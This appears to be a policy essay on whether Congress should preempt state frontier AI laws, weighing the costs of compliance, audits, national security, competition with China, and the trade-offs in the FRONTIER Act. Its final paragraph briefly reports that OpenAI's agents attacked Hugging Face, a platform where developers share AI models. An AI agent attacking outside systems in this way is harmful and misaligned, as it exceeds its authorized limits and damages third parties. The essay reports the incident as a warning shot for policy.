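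The count measures how active state legislators have been and doesn't show what their laws cost. It covers all AI-related laws, and the two frontier laws signed that year, in California and New York, equal about 1 percent of the total. Frazier and Thierer give no dollar figure. For the burden on small firms, they cite an essay from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. The firm probably knows roughly what start-ups spend on lawyers, but it also has a financial interest in reducing that spending.

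A useful estimate would measure how much uniformity saves, which is much less than the total cost of complying with state laws. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year on California's law and only $300,000 more on each of New York's and Illinois's, because most of the documents are the same. If a single federal rule also cost $2 million, uniformity would save $600,000. An estimate that counted $2 million for each state law would put the burden at $6 million, ten times the saving.

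The argument about small firms is weak against the state frontier laws, because most of their duties apply only to large developers. It is stronger against AB 2013, California's training-data law, which has no size threshold. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists that law among those the June draft would preempt and criticizes it for requiring open-source developers and start-ups to comply along with the largest labs. Congress could solve that problem by preempting that one law, or California could exempt small firms.

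CSIS compared the texts of nine frameworks for frontier AI: six state bills, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from the AI developer Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework. They differ on incident deadlines, outside evaluation and whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the transparency provisions of the three enacted state laws "substantially identical". Comparing texts can show which documents a company has to produce, but not what they cost or whether officials in Albany and Sacramento will interpret the same words in the same way.

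The similarity among existing state disclosure laws weakens both sides' claims about them. A developer gains little when one disclosure rule replaces three nearly identical ones, and the public loses little if the federal rule copies them. The dispute matters mostly for laws that states have not yet passed. A developer could send the same documents to twenty more states if they all copied California's text, but it might need twenty audits if each state wrote its own audit standard.

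### Whose voters decide

Frazier and Thierer also object on democratic grounds that New York and California should not dictate rules to laboratories elsewhere. They complain that Governor Kathy Hochul boasted of setting the "national standard" when she signed the RAISE Act. Their objection is strongest against a rule that changes the model itself. Californians elect 52 of the 435 members of the House, so they would have a large say in a federal rule but could not set it alone.

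But Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that the New York and California laws became more moderate before they passed, and suggest that Congress "federalize those standards" through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. They therefore object mainly to states, rather than Congress, adopting the rules.

Obernolte and Trahan argue that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all fifty, and that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough". This is a good reason to have a federal rule, but a federal minimum would protect people in every state just as a maximum would.

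Polling offers limited help. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The result is evidence against banning state laws without a federal rule in their place, but it does not show which government people want to act. A respondent who wanted more regulation could support a strict federal law that overrides the states or a modest one that lets them go further.

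### National security and federal capacity

Bullock, who makes the most detailed case for federal leadership, argues that AI may have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country will probably need demanding regulation, and only the federal government has the staff, expertise and constitutional position to carry it out. Building that capacity takes much longer than a few months, so the work should start before an emergency.

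Under Illinois's audit requirement, developers choose and pay their own auditors. The law requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but it gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers the least trouble, with little except the chance of a later lawsuit to restrain them. Under the June draft, a federal agency could license auditors, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licenses of auditors who broke them.

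California's law has a similar weakness. Bullock reports that xAI complies by publishing a brief, general safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which now receives $15 million, according to Trahan's office.

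The federal government already intervenes without such a system. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from public use altogether. Bullock criticizes the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and for giving the company no due process, without judging whether the decision was wise.

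All of this supports a strong federal law, but it doesn't show that states must stop regulating, because federally licensed auditors could work while New York kept its 72-hour deadline. National security justifies a federal maximum only where a state rule would interfere with it. If a state made developers publish test results that revealed how a model could help build a weapon, federal officials would have good reason to override that requirement. They would have much less reason to object to a confidential report to a governor's office.

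Federal capacity also protects people only if officials use it. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The Commerce Department missed the March deadline in President Trump's order for listing "onerous" state laws, and Andy Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found that the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement was more than two months late. The agencies may have had legal doubts about those tasks, but their delays suggest that a new federal program may not start on time even if the president supports it. Jung works at the think tank TechFreedom and favors federal oversight, yet he concluded that a patchwork of state rules seemed inevitable.

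### Competition with China

The White House and its allies link uniform rules to the race with China. Trump's December 2025 order asked for a single standard instead of "50 discordant State ones", and Frazier and Thierer argue that a patchwork would make it harder for the United States to stay ahead. Obernolte and Trahan are more worried about diplomacy. Other countries are writing AI standards that suit their own interests, and the two sponsors want American-led standards to compete with them.

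The state frontier laws are unlikely to delay developers. CSIS finds that the European Union's rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any American state law. A developer that sells in Europe therefore already faces broader rules than New York's, and overriding New York's law would hardly speed it up. Chinese developers have little to gain from a rival's paperwork but might gain a great deal from its stolen model weights, so security rules help a developer compete even though they also burden it. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that guardrails and innovation are both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

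If a future state law required months of testing before release, competitors abroad could release similar models in the meantime, and American companies could lose customers without the world becoming much safer. Supporters of a federal minimum can answer that the strictest state proposals have failed so far, but one could still pass in any of the fifty states, especially after a serious accident.

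### Experiments and frozen rules

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws and Congress has enacted none, so supporters of a federal minimum argue that states should stay free to act. CSIS describes the states as test beds, and mandatory outside review illustrates this. Legislators in New York and California dropped the requirement, in New York's case after fierce opposition, but Illinois adopted it. The FRONTIER Act now proposes it for large developers nationwide.

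The sponsors can reply that the state experiments have already produced results, which Congress should now apply everywhere. Trahan's office describes the June draft as raising the leading state laws to national standards, and Bullock finds that the draft copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. But the most interesting experiment, Illinois's audit requirement, won't apply to developers until 2028. A federal maximum passed before then would end it before anyone learned whether it worked.

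The more serious worry, which Buzbee and Bullock share, is that a maximum would lock in rules that turn out to be too weak. Bullock adds that legislators always meant the three state laws as a foundation for stronger ones. A maximum could also weaken existing rules, such as California's watermarking law, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. The June draft would have preempted part of that law and asked a federal standards agency to develop voluntary standards instead. This would have given companies one national approach, but Californians would have lost binding requirements.

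Defenders of the FRONTIER Act answer that its private verifiers can keep up with the technology even if Congress cannot. Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected reactions to the bill in *What They're Saying*, where Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom favors competing independent verifiers who answer for the results over writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says such organizations let oversight evolve as fast as AI does.

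This is a good answer on the subjects the bill covers, since a verifier can decide in 2028 that a developer's 2026 defenses against cyberattacks are out of date. But it cannot add a duty that Congress left out, such as a channel for whistleblowers, and it has no power over companies too small to need a verifier. A national law can also be flexible without excluding the states. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises that the SAFE AI Act will adapt as the technology changes, and the same bill would let states go further.

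The argument that states will enforce the rules when Washington does not has weakened. Trahan's office designed the June draft so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", and the July bill also lets state attorneys general bring their own cases. But the attorneys general could enforce only the federal rule, even if it was lax.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Legislators seldom choose between a maximum and a minimum that are equally likely to pass. Bullock recounts that Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to sign a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan finally agreed to limits on the states, and wrote that Mythos had been one of her reasons, while Obernolte accepted federal duties for developers. Republican support depended on preemption, so someone who would prefer a minimum has to decide whether getting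 a federal law is worth accepting those limits.

An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose an advocate values the federal duties at 10 points and the state laws, including those states would pass over the next few years, at 4. A bill that overrides the state laws has a 30 percent chance of passing, and one that preserves them has a 10 percent chance. If either bill fails, the state laws remain.

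- The overriding bill is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 points.
- The preserving bill is worth 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 points.

The advocate should support the overriding bill. If the state laws are worth 8 points instead, the overriding bill totals 8.6 and the minimum totals 9, so the advocate should hold out for a minimum. With these chances of passage, the better choice changes when the state laws are worth about two thirds as much as the federal duties. The calculation somewhat favors the minimum because it counts state and federal duties in full even where they overlap.

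People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about preemption because they make different guesses about politics. Advocates have more to lose from a maximum if they expect states to pass much stronger laws after 2027, or if they think a minimum could pass. The coming change of control in Congress should improve the chances of a minimum, but Trump would still have to sign it, and in November 2025 he said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

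Whether preemption is a fair trade also depends on how much state law the bill would displace. Bullock would consider it "a very reasonable compromise" to trade state transparency, audit and reporting laws on catastrophic risk for federal laws on the same subjects, but thought the June draft would displace far more. Courts would probably ask whether a state law had the effect of regulating AI development, whatever the legislature called it. Under that test, the draft would have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock also thought it made no political sense to give up child-safety laws that have powerful supporters for a bill that did nothing for child safety.

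In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws for nothing. Her first claim is fair, at least for the draft's three years, but the second goes too far. The draft required audits and incident reports in every state and, according to Trahan's office, preserved generally applicable laws such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy.

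### Where governments, companies and advocates stand

Some opponents reject the bargain altogether. When Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill in November 2025, the Office of Sen. Markey (2025) circulated a letter urging Senate Democrats to oppose the whole bill. EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

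| Who | What should happen to state AI laws |
|---|---|
| White House | Congress should preempt those that impose "undue burdens" |
| Senator Ted Cruz | In 2025 he proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation, then a five-year one |
| Frazier and Thierer | Congress should set frontier standards; states should enforce general laws and govern their own use of AI |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Federal law should replace state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
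| Bullock | Congress should preempt narrowly, one issue at a time |
| Anthropic | Any preemption should be narrow, with doubts resolved in favor of the states |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | States should be free to adopt stronger protections |
| Representative Valerie Foushee | Congress should not preempt state laws at all |

Jung reads a lot into Anthropic's statement by taking it as a sign that the private sector has started to turn against preemption. CSIS notes that Anthropic offered its earlier transparency proposal for use at the federal, state or international level, so the company had never made a single federal rule a condition of its support. In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful frontier models, which would be much stricter than anything the three states require, but a company can support strict rules without taking a position on who should write them.

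Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell want a uniform federal standard, but their bill relies on voluntary best practices, which CAISI would help federal agencies develop. Jung expects this to displace state laws by letting the agencies occupy the field. That seems unlikely, because courts rarely find field preemption and voluntary advice leaves states plenty of room to impose duties.

The clearest changes of position came between June and July, and the main reason was the breadth of preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because it would have barred states from adopting even light transparency and evaluation rules. After the sponsors narrowed the clause to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the federal rules cover, the group endorsed the FRONTIER Act as "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock moved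 even further, calling the June draft "net-negative as written" but the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though still flawed. By then the sponsors had made the main changes Bullock asked for.

The sponsors changed their position the most, over seven weeks of criticism. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the June draft so that its sponsors could develop it into a better bill, and he praised the result.

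Others were only partly satisfied. The general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI called the July bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation also considered the bill an improvement but asked for critical changes, and by September it was campaigning for a federal minimum. Trahan's office left the group's reaction out of those it collected, so the collection reflects the views of the bill's supporters rather than opinion in general.

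The need for some federal law became less controversial over the summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, ten House members demanded immediate action. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists Obernolte, Jacobs and Foushee among the signers. The three hold different views of preemption, but they agreed that Congress should respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur".
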